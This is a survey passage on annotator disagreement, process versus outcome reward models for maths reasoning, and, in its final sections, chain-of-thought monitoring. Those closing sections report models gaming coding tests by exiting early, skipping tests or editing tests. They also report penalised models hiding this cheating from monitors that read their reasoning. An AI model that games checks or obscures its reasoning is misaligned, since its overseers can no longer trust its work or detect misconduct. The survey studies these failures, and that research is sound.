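In film reviews, people disagreed about the evidence but hardly ever about the label. With hate speech, they also disagree about the label, because they have different ideas of what counts as offensive. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts that three annotators each labelled as normal, offensive or hateful. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights. For a Portuguese dataset with two expert annotators and only two labels, alpha was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the highlights. Alpha is not strictly comparable across datasets, but these results suggest that agreement on labels is a poor guide to agreement on reasons.

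Annotators may also have good reasons for different labels. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) describes *VariErr NLI*, a dataset built to separate this kind of variation from mistakes. Four annotators labelled about 500 sentence pairs with the same three labels as e-SNLI. They could choose more than one label per pair, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose, which produced 1,933 explained labels. In a second round, each annotator judged whether every explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. If an explanation fails this test, the label is probably a mistake. If explanations for two different labels pass, the pair has more than one defensible answer.

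The annotators often disagreed. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found agreement between pairs of annotators of 0.31 to 0.41 on Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance. They describe how two people can both notice that the sentences share many words and still choose different labels. One takes the overlap as enough for entailment, while the other chooses "neutral" because the second sentence adds something the first does not support.

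Chen and colleagues also found that the differences between annotators were partly stable. After they removed much of the influence of the sentences being explained, a classifier could identify which of the four annotators had written a single explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Its accuracy rose to 96% when it used the average of 50 explanations by one annotator. Random slips would not produce this pattern. But a stable difference is not necessarily worth keeping, because annotators can be consistent in their phrasing or in a misunderstanding.

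### Information or error

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers too often treat disagreement as noise. They separate annotation errors, such as misread instructions and wrong clicks, from differences caused by real ambiguity or people's values. Better training and interfaces can reduce the errors, but the other differences would remain among careful annotators. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which people compared model outputs. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and annotation error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. A model trained on majority votes learns to be as decisive about contested examples as about uncontested ones.

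Developers can instead train on the whole spread of annotators' opinions. If two out of three annotators highlight a word, it scores 1 under a majority vote but 0.67 in a "soft" rationale. Muscato and colleagues compared the two approaches on HateXplain. With one method, soft labels and rationales brought the model's predictions closer to the annotators' split, and a standard measure of the distance between them fell from 0.180 to 0.120. Accuracy against the majority label fell from 69.6% to 68.4%, but this difference could be noise because they used one random seed. Soft training therefore reduced accuracy little here, but it mainly helps a developer who wants to predict disagreement.

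The evidence that explanations help predict each annotator's labels is weaker than it looks. Sarumi and colleagues compared a classifier from earlier work with two systems that also generated each annotator's explanations. The earlier classifier had an F1 score of 70.5, and the two systems scored 93.9 and 92.3. But in the system that scored 92.3, the explanation generator could not pass any training signal back to the classifier, so something other than the explanations may account for much of the gain.

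The best argument for filtering comes from tasks with an accepted answer. McDonnell and colleagues discarded judgments whose copied passages overlapped little with those of other workers, which raised the accuracy of five combined judgments from 92% to 96%. The filter worked because accurate workers tended to choose similar passages. On hate speech, the same filter could discard the judgment of the only annotator who recognised a slur.

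Reasons can also expose errors in the accepted answers. In a pilot study by McDonnell and colleagues, workers mostly agreed with one another and with a member of the research team, but not with the official judgments. The team never found out why and switched to another set of judgments. They noted that they might have been able to solve the problem if the official judges had left rationales.

When a system must give one answer, Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which issue a binding ruling by majority vote and also record the dissenting opinions. Deciding which labels to discard requires looking at the annotators' reasons. It makes sense to remove a label if the reason for it fails on inspection, but if the reasons on both sides hold up, a majority vote hides a real disagreement without resolving it.

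### When people grade steps

Grade-school maths should be an easy case for filtering, since each problem has one right answer and a grader can check each calculation. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake in the model's solution. They defined a major mistake as a step that states something incorrect or that a solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. The steps before that mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect.

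Even so, only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test, which asked them to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers had agreed. The researchers then had two people grade a fifth of the training problems and dropped four annotators who agreed with their partners less than 75% of the time. This removed 21% of the data and left 1,560 solutions. The researchers inspected the disagreements and found that the dropped annotators had usually made errors, so the filtering was justified.

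After this clean-up, annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. These figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers measured agreement on the same problems they had used to decide which annotators to remove. On a different set of solutions, all with correct final answers, annotators agreed 87% of the time about whether the reasoning was free of mistakes, but kappa was only 0.34. Most of these solutions were sound, so two people who usually answered "no mistakes" would agree about 80% of the time by chance.

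Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to how obvious the mistakes are. A wrong final answer usually has a clear cause, while a mistake in a solution with the right answer can be subtle. One annotator marked a solution to a fish-counting problem wrong because it had a blank line before the answer, and the researchers disagreed. For one of their best models, trace error was 0% if both graders had to find a mistake and 6.8% if one was enough. Step grades can add the most when the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong, and graders also agree least on those solutions.

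Asking annotators for more than a grade caused further problems. Uesato and colleagues at first had annotators write a corrected version of the faulty step. Some annotators stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model was using a different valid approach, and the team had no easy way to measure agreement between corrections.

Lightman and colleagues worked on a far larger scale and used harder problems. Before the main collection phase, they had labellers grade 30 test questions and admitted those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. For each test question, the researchers marked which steps it would be reasonable to call incorrect. They added 10 to 20 more test questions in each round of collection and removed labellers whose performance fell too far. The labellers could see the final answer but not a reference solution, so that they would not favour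 one method of reaching it.

PRM800K, the training dataset, contains about 800,000 of the 1,085,590 step labels collected. The remaining quarter of the labels were collected for quality control or came from tasks that labellers could not complete, so their exclusion does not measure error or disagreement. The 75% threshold was only the minimum for admitting labellers, so it does not show how often they agreed in the main dataset.

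Lightman and colleagues used the neutral grade for ambiguous steps, such as one that is technically valid but a poor idea. This let them decide later whether to count such steps as correct. Like a soft rationale, the neutral grade keeps some information that a right-or-wrong label would discard.

Task design affected labelling time here too. In an early phase, labellers graded several alternatives for each step and could write their own when all of them were bad. They spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the main phase, they graded complete solutions and stopped at the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues point out that when nobody can easily check a final answer, judging whether a solution is right means looking for its first mistake anyway. Grading steps then takes about as much work as labelling the outcome, for much the same reason that highlighting adds little work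 for someone who has read a review carefully. When a program can check the answer, outcome labels take almost no labeller time, so the time spent grading steps is all extra.

### Labelling steps by repeated sampling

Developers can avoid that cost by having a program label the steps. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, judge a step by whether it can lead to the right answer. They stop a solution after the step, have a language model complete it $N$ times, and compare the resulting answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. This gives two possible labels:

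$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The soft label estimates the same quantity that Bachmann and colleagues call potential. The table shows possible labels for the mask problem, where a man goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing, and the answer for two days is 12. The success counts, out of eight completions per step, are invented.

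| Step | Sound? | Completions that reach 12 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | Yes | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 3 + 2 = 5 masks a day | No | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| There are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12 masks | No | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows the weakness of hard labels. The faulty step counts as good if the model corrects the mistake in even one completion, or reaches 12 by luck. The soft label handles that case better, but it gives the false statement in the last row a perfect score. That step already contains the right answer, so its label only repeats the outcome label.

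This is a general problem for solutions that reach the right answer. Each step in such a solution has already led to that answer, so a hard label will seldom mark any of them as wrong. Repeated sampling is therefore weakest on the same solutions on which Uesato and colleagues' annotators disagreed.

Hard labels can also reject good steps. On a hard problem, the model might reach the correct answer from a sound step only 5% of the time. All eight attempts would then fail about 66% of the time ($0.95^8$), and the step would get a hard label of 0. The labels therefore depend on the skill of the model that completes the solutions. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their definition introduces noise, but found the labels good enough to train a useful process reward model. They used hard labels for convenience.

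The main advantage of automatic labelling is scale. Shao and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions, compared with about 75,000 in the PRM800K training set and 1,560 in Uesato and colleagues' dataset. This replaces human labour with computation. If the solutions averaged five steps, eight completions per step would come to about 17.6 million completions. Some newer methods avoid generating these completions by training a grader only on verdicts on final answers.

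All of these automatic methods need a reliable final answer. When one annotator calls a post offensive and another calls it normal, there is no agreed $a^*$ to compare with the completions. A developer could use the majority label, but the program would then mark down any step that led to the minority's answer, however good the reasoning. Human graders would face the same difficulty with the two annotators who noticed the same words. The graders could agree that the observation was correct but disagree about the inference that followed.

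Research on annotation therefore predicts that step labels will be affordable and fairly consistent where people or programs can check correctness, though less so for flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. It also predicts that annotators will disagree about step labels where correctness is a matter of judgment, and that collecting more labels will not settle the disagreement.

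## Rewarding correct steps compared with rewarding correct answers

Once people or programs have labelled the steps of enough solutions, a developer can train a process reward model to grade the steps of new solutions. Checking only the final answer takes far less work when a program can do it, so grading steps is worthwhile only if it adds something that checking answers doesn't. In early experiments it did, at least on hard problems. But training on checked answers has since produced much stronger models than the ones used in those experiments.

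### From step grades to a score

A process reward model is usually a language model itself. Lightman and colleagues trained one that predicts each step's grade as a single token, so training needed only ordinary next-token prediction. The model can grade a whole solution in one forward pass.

Uesato and colleagues used nearly the same design for both kinds of reward model. Each model predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. The process reward model's target was whether all the steps so far were correct. The outcome reward model's target was whether the final answer was correct, so it was the same for every step in a solution.

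One problem from Lightman and colleagues' labelling interface is to find the numerator $x$ of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The two solutions below and their probabilities are invented.

| | Solution A | Probability correct | Solution B | Probability correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 |
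| Step 2 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.95 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.10 |
| Step 3 | x = 14 | 0.97 | x = 7 | 0.90 |
| Product | | 0.90 | | 0.09 |
| Minimum | | 0.95 | | 0.10 |

Solution B forgets to double the 7. Its last step follows correctly from the faulty one, so a grader that judges each step separately may still rate that step highly. The solution's overall score is low whether the developer multiplies the probabilities or takes the smallest.

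The two rules can disagree when solutions differ in length. Eight steps at 0.95 each have a product of 0.66, while three steps at 0.90 each have a product of 0.73. Multiplying favours the shorter solution, although each of its steps is less certain, and taking the minimum favours the longer one. The choice made little difference in tests by Lightman and colleagues, who tried both rules, counting neutral grades as positive and then as negative. Accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 78.2%.

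A developer can use the scores to pick the best of many solutions, or to weight a vote among them. Suppose three solutions to the fraction problem answer 7, with scores of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.05, and one answers 14, with a score of 0.90. A majority vote picks 7. Adding up the scores for each answer gives 0.24 for 7 and 0.90 for 14, so the weighted vote picks 14.

The scores can also guide training. Uesato and colleagues had the solver (the model that writes the solutions) propose 96 versions of its next step, kept the one with the highest process reward, and continued until it reached an answer. They then trained the solver to imitate the resulting solutions. With an outcome reward model, they kept the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions. With no reward model, they kept solutions whose final answers were right. They ran up to five rounds, which optimizes the solver against the grader less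 than the thousands of updates in later reinforcement learning.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues tested these methods on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. Some solvers began by imitating the dataset's worked solutions. Others had only five worked examples in their prompt, so they learned almost entirely from final answers. In the test, each solver generated 96 solutions to every problem, and the system chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

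Two people then checked the reasoning on 200 correctly answered problems for each system. The low end of each trace error range in the table counts only traces in which both people found a mistake, and the high end counts traces in which at least one did.

| How the solver started | Further training rewarded | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
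| Imitation | No further training | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Five examples | Right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | Right answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation | No further training | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Five examples | Outcome reward model's score | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
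| Imitation | Outcome reward model's score | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation | Process reward model's score | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Without a reward model, training on final answers and imitating full solutions gave similar shares of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. Training on final answers also required much less human-written text, one to four tokens per question instead of hundreds. But the model trained on final answers more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

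Uesato and colleagues report a best trace error of 12.4% for training directly on final answers, 5.5% for training on an outcome reward model's scores, and 3.8% for the step-based method. The first two figures come from solvers that started with five examples, so comparing them is fair, although their ranges overlap. The third comes from a solver that had also imitated human solutions. When a solver with the same start was trained on final answers, its trace error was 3.7%. The experiment suggests that human-approved reasoning helps if it is included somewhere in training, but not that the reward has to be based on individual steps. The gaps between 3.4%, 3.5% and 3.8% are each less than one solution in 200.

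The outcome reward model did well because it had largely learned to grade steps. Its judgments matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer internally. They caution that this may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. The process reward model also relied on outcome training, because it had only 1,560 graded solutions to learn from and started from the outcome reward model's parameters.

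Step grades had little advantage in reinforcement learning. When the solver wrote only its most likely solution instead of 96 solutions, its error rate was 41.1% after imitation alone. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 35.0% with final answers, 34.4% with the process reward model and 31.2% with the outcome reward model. Step feedback also didn't noticeably help on a different set of pre-algebra problems, where every version got 60–70% wrong.

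Low trace error did seem to help the system identify answers that might be wrong. When a solver trained to imitate worked solutions skipped the 30% of questions with the lowest reward-model scores, its error rate on the rest was about a fifth of its rate on all questions. For the solver trained on final answers, it was about a third.

### Harder problems and many more labels

Lightman and colleagues tested only how well each reward model chose among a solver's solutions. They did not train the solver with reinforcement learning, so it could not adapt to the reward models. All the models were versions of GPT-4, and the problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. Choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model, and its lead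 grew with the number of solutions.

The process reward model sometimes recognised a correct solution that the solver rarely produced. Only about 0.1% of the solver's attempts correctly simplified $\tan 100^\circ + 4\sin 100^\circ$ to $-\sqrt{3}$, and the reward model found one of them. But it also missed plausible mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball to Alice's, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The reward model accepted a step that counted five ways for Bob to return a ball of the right colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of whichever colour Alice moved.

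The two reward models had trained on different data. The outcome reward model saw 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the process reward model, whose training set consisted mostly of persuasive wrong ones. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

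- a grade for each step, up to the first mistake
- one grade for the whole solution, "correct" only if the large model accepted every step
- a check of the final answer

Step grades worked best at every training set size. Whole-solution grades beat answer checks because they did not reward right answers reached by faulty reasoning. Step grades therefore helped both by removing misleading labels and by showing where each mistake was.

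Choosing which solutions to grade also reduced the amount of data needed. Lightman and colleagues trained a small grader on one solution per problem and used it to find wrong solutions that looked convincing. When these made up 80% of the training set, step grading became about 2.6 times as data-efficient. This figure compares two ways of choosing solutions for step grading, not step grades with outcome labels.

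They also tried 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each.

| Exam | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (maths competitions) | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

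On the three AP exams, which American secondary school students take, the outcome reward model did worse than a simple vote. The process reward model adapted better to new questions, though these were short science and maths problems much like its training data.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Uesato and colleagues mainly to the amount of supervision. In their own experiments, a small amount of step grading performed about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling, and step grading outperformed outcome labelling as the number of graded solutions grew. They also used a stronger model and harder problems, but the gains with smaller models suggest that a large model is not essential. Another possible reason is that Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model had already learned to find many of the faulty steps on GSM8K, so step labels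 had less to add.

### Training on checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first model, R1-Zero, trained without grades for its reasoning steps. Reinforcement learning rewarded only right answers and the correct format. A program compared maths answers with the known result and ran code against tests.

For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compared their rewards $r_i$:

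$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right solution gets an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, ignoring the format reward. Every token in a solution gets the same credit, including tokens in any mistaken steps.

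On AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It scored 95.9% on MATH-500, the same 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had used, with one attempt at each instead of the best of 1,860. These results show that a strong model can improve greatly without step grades. They don't show that answer checks are better than step grades, because the two studies used very different models.

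DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because a solver can learn to exploit their mistakes in long training runs. Retraining the reward models to keep up would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises two further reasons from DeepSeek's early, failed attempts with process reward models: steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and it was hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

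Partway through an algebra problem, R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to re-examine its work. A human grader who stops at the first mistake would never reach the correction, and one very low step score would give the whole solution a low score even if the model later fixed the error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such self-correction would not have emerged if rewards had controlled each step. DeepSeek did not run that comparison, but graders would at least need different rules for reasoning that includes abandoned attempts.

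Training on answers also left R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek first trained the full R1 model to imitate thousands of more readable examples, then added a reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests that have no checkable answer, but applied their preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

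This kind of training is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes it as a core driver of progress in reasoning models.

### Step grades when every answer is wrong

GRPO learns nothing from the rewards when every solution in a group is wrong, because each reward equals the group's mean. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, and its attempts are independent, all $G$ solutions in a group are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. At a 5% success rate, 16 attempts would all fail 44% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got no reward on 41.7% of MATH problems before training and on 39.3% after one pass through the data.

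VeriGate, their method, uses step grades only for these groups. If some answers are right and some wrong, it trains on the answers as usual. If all are wrong, a process reward model scores each step, and the method credits step $j$ of solution $i$ with its own score and those of all later steps:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

where $S_i$ is the number of steps and $r_{i,k}$ the score of step $k$. VeriGate then compares these credits across the group, much as GRPO compares answers. A failed solution can therefore still teach the solver something if parts of it look better than the alternatives.

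The table gives accuracy for two sizes of Qwen model. The averages cover six maths tests.

| What training rewarded | 1.5B model, GSM8K | 1.5B model, average | 7B model, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 71.1% | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Product of step scores only | 31.2% | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| VeriGate's step credits only | 67.7% | 21.7% | not reported |
| VeriGate: answers, or step credits if all are wrong | 72.1% | 27.8% | 43.6% |

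Replacing the answer check with step scores badly hurt the small model and slightly hurt the larger one. Using step scores as a fallback helped both, but by only 3.0 and 1.6 points on average. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative changes. For example, the larger model's AIME accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10.00%, a 50% relative gain from one more correct answer out of 30. A variant of GRPO that uses no step scores also raised the small model's average to 26.6%, achieving more than half of VeriGate's improvement.

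VeriGate falls back on the process reward model when a problem is too hard for the solver. However, the model's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems, where it gave low scores to many correct solutions.

### Learning to grade steps from answers

TIPS, the method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trains the grader on outcome labels alone. The grader still learns to judge steps, because finding a mistake is a good way to tell that the answer is wrong. In one example, a solution claims that $0^{(5^{6431564})}$ equals 1 because any positive integer to the power of 0 is 1. A grader that detects that the solution has swapped the base and exponent can reject the answer without already knowing the correct one.

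Uesato and colleagues saw an early form of this when their outcome reward model learned to imitate step labels. TIPS adds written reasoning before the verdict. Training improved a 4-billion-parameter grader by 13.9 points on ProcessBench when it could reason first, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give labels immediately.

The paper uses information theory to explain when the method should work:

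$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\geq\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side measures how much the grader's reasoning $Z$ reveals about which steps are correct, $Y$, beyond what the grader could tell before reasoning, $R$. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome $D$ before reasoning, $H_b(P_e)$ is a penalty for the grader's error rate $P_e$, and $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the grader knew which steps were correct.

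Suppose right and wrong answers are equally likely, which gives 1 bit of uncertainty, and the grader errs 10% of the time, a penalty of 0.47 bits. In maths, knowing which steps are correct leaves little uncertainty about whether the answer is right. If 0.1 bits remain, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If 0.5 bits remain, the minimum falls to 0.03. The second case is more like an agent task, such as finding information online, where an attempt can fail because the agent never took a necessary action, even if nothing it did was clearly wrong.

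The best 4-billion-parameter grader's score on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2, but its accuracy at finding the first error in agent tasks rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. A comparable grader trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5 on ProcessBench. However, it used an older model that did not reason before grading, so the gap is weak evidence about the value of human labels.

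Better step grading also improved answers only slightly. When the grader chose among eight solutions to each problem, accuracy averaged 72.8% before TIPS training and 73.3% after. Majority voting gave 67.8%, and perfect choices would have given 78.1%. Training on outcome labels doesn't always produce a good step grader. One older Qwen model kept improving at judging outcomes while its step judgments got worse, apparently because it had learned to detect that a solution was wrong without finding the mistake.

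### What theory says about the gap

The theorem of Jia and colleagues, under which outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data as solutions get longer, rests on several assumptions:

- The developer has a fixed set of solutions, drawn independently from one policy.
- Each solution's outcome is the sum of the true rewards for its steps.
- The true reward function is among the candidates the developer considers.
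- The data adequately cover the steps that a new policy would take.

A fitted reward could overrate the first half of a solution by 0.3 and underrate the second half by 0.3, and still get the total right. But if many solutions pass through the same midpoint, different first and second halves will combine, and errors that vary from one solution to another will make some of the totals wrong. If the errors are the same for every solution that passes through the midpoint, they also cancel in new solutions and do no harm.

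This argument depends on different solutions passing through the same intermediate states. In a language model, the state is usually all the text so far, so two solutions that differ early share no later state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage then has to hold for whole solutions instead of single steps. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 steps, it is about a million ($2^{20}$) times as likely to write the whole solution, and the theorem's bound on the data grows by the same factor.

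Treating differently worded texts with the same meaning as one state would make midpoints more common. Emadi does this, counting "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" as the same. But in Emadi's model, merging states weakens the signal, because good and bad early steps increasingly lead to the same later states. With 10,000 outcomes, a learner can judge steps up to about 47 places from the end if the signal keeps 85% of its strength at each step, and up to about 72 if it keeps 90%. Sampling more solutions from the same starting point helps only a little when their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of them provides at most as much information as ten independent ones.

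*The Deterministic Horizon* finds the smaller gap of $n/\ln n$ described earlier, for the task of learning to verify solutions. The gap exists only if two solvers can give the same distribution of answers while reasoning differently. The proof uses solvers that succeed equally often overall but each make extra mistakes at a different hidden step. Step labels reveal the weak step, while a learner given only final answers has to search for it. The thesis reports a measured 4.8-fold saving on MATH, close to the 5.4 that its formula gives for an average chain of 14.3 steps. Since $n/\ln n$ grows more slowly than $n$, the gap is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem.

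DeepSeek's results suggest that the exponential gap in Emadi's model is too large for current reasoning models. R1 learned to reason mainly from outcomes, and it used an average of 8,793 tokens per problem on one set of competition questions. Emadi assumes that a single wrong step ruins the answer, but R1 can correct its mistakes. A pretrained model can also already carry out many of the steps, so it doesn't have to learn each of them from final answers.

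Some step labels use repeated sampling to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer after a step. Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding the *change* in this chance leads to the best policy, while rewarding its *level* can lead to a worse one. As a rough illustration, suppose a solver with a 90% chance of success writes ten steps that only restate the problem. It would earn 0.9 for each step, or 9 in total, if the level were rewarded, and nothing if the change were rewarded.

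### Data, task type and checkability

Research on highlights predicted that step feedback would help most when labels are scarce and a model cannot find the faulty step itself. The maths results largely agree. Step labels added little on GSM8K, where an outcome reward model could already recognise many sound steps, but they added more on MATH. VeriGate's gains come from problems where every answer is wrong, so outcome labels give the solver nothing to compare. Labels are no longer scarce when a program can check unlimited answers and the model sometimes succeeds, as with R1-Zero. TIPS fits the expectation that better pretrained models need fewer human reasons, since its grader learned to find mistakes without step labels.

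Research on written explanations suggested that supervising a model's reasoning would help on tasks that need intermediate results and might hurt on tasks the model can answer directly. Experiments on step rewards have mainly tested the first part of this prediction, because nearly all of them use maths or similar problems. None of the experiments described here rewards reasoning steps on sentiment or topic classification, where the older research found that explanations often lowered accuracy.

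Annotators agree most about steps when correctness is clear, but on those tasks a program can often check the final answer too, and developers have mostly used that cheaper signal instead of step grades. Uesato and colleagues recommend process feedback for tasks that lack a reliable and complete measure of success, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that outcome rewards may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. But people often disagree about what a good step is on these tasks. Step grades are probably most useful when the result is hard to check but the individual steps are not, as in a long written proof with no final number to compare.

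## Rewarding or penalising what a chain of thought says

A grader can check whether $5x = 6x - 14$ follows from the line before it. But when a coding model writes that it will fix a function properly, the grader can't tell from the sentence whether it will, and can only judge whether the statement looks acceptable. The model can therefore earn a better score by changing only its wording.

A model's reasoning is often the best evidence an overseer has of whether the model is cheating, and rewarding the model for acceptable reasoning can make that evidence less reliable. Researchers who trained sentiment classifiers on human rationales didn't have this worry, because nobody relied on the explanations to catch misconduct.

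### Monitoring without a penalty

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, measured how useful that evidence can be. OpenAI was training an advanced reasoning model on coding tasks that rewarded it for making a set of tests pass. The model learned to earn the reward without doing the work, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by causing the tests to be skipped. Both tricks spread to nearly every task. Because they leave recognisable text in the code, the researchers could count them afterwards and see what a monitor had missed.

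The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, prompted to look for signs of cheating in a stronger model's work. One version received the stronger model's actions and final output, and the other also received its reasoning.

| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both tricks combined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

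Precision is the share of flagged solutions that contained one of the two tricks. It understates how often the monitor was right, because flags for other kinds of cheating count here as false alarms. Reading the reasoning cut the share of missed cheats from 40% to 5%. The researchers found few cheats that the monitor had not flagged, but had not searched for them systematically.

### What a penalty removed

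If a monitor can spot cheating in a model's reasoning, a developer might try penalising the model whenever the monitor flags it. Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced model. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this, and they counted a solution as cheating if it passed only because the tests had changed. One copy of the model earned its reward by passing the tests, while the other also had to avoid being flagged by a GPT-4o monitor that read only the model's reasoning.

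The penalised model wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the unpenalised one. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. Without the penalty, the monitor was catching nearly every cheat by halfway through training. The invented numbers below follow the same pattern.

| Per 100 solutions | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
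| Cheating | 60 | 40 |
| Cheating and flagged | 57 | 1 |
| Cheating and not flagged | 3 | 39 |

Cheating has fallen by only a third, and there are 13 times as many undetected cheats as before. A developer who saw only the flags would wrongly conclude that cheating had almost disappeared.

The monitor also stopped being useful as a filter. Baker and colleagues simulated a system that let each model try a task up to 32 times and accepted the first solution the monitor didn't flag. Early in training, the penalised model gave more genuine solutions than the unpenalised model without getting more cheats accepted. About a quarter of the way through, its accepted cheats began to rise quickly, while the unpenalised model's stayed rare. By the middle of training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the unpenalised model's attempts, which is inconvenient but at least lets the developer see that something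 is wrong.

A little pressure on the reasoning therefore helped, but more did harm. Baker and colleagues could tell when it became harmful because they had built the tasks around a form of cheating that a program could count. Developers usually have no such count, which is why they want a monitor, so it is difficult for them to know when to stop. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the reasoning out of the reward and accepting a "monitorability tax", meaning a somewhat weaker or more expensive model. If a developer wants to show users presentable reasoning, a second model can summarise it.

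The experiment is limited because editing a test takes little thought, and because the monitor would have caught more if it had also seen the model's actions. Baker and colleagues think complicated cheats may be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning, though they expect this protection to weaken as models improve.

Baker and colleagues also conclude that process supervision can make a model less transparent, as it did here when the model was trained on a monitor's verdict on its reasoning. Earlier writers had often considered process supervision safer than outcome supervision, because it trains models to reason in ways that people endorse. Baker and colleagues leave open whether developers could safely apply it to only part of a chain of thought.

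### When nobody grades the reasoning

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward removes the direct pressure on it, but some indirect pressure remains. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that training against a monitor that sees only a model's outputs can still produce reasoning in which a monitor cannot detect bad behaviour. It identifies two causes:

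- A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe as well.
- Each token depends on the ones before it, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely. Rewarding the output then reinforces the reasoning that preceded it.

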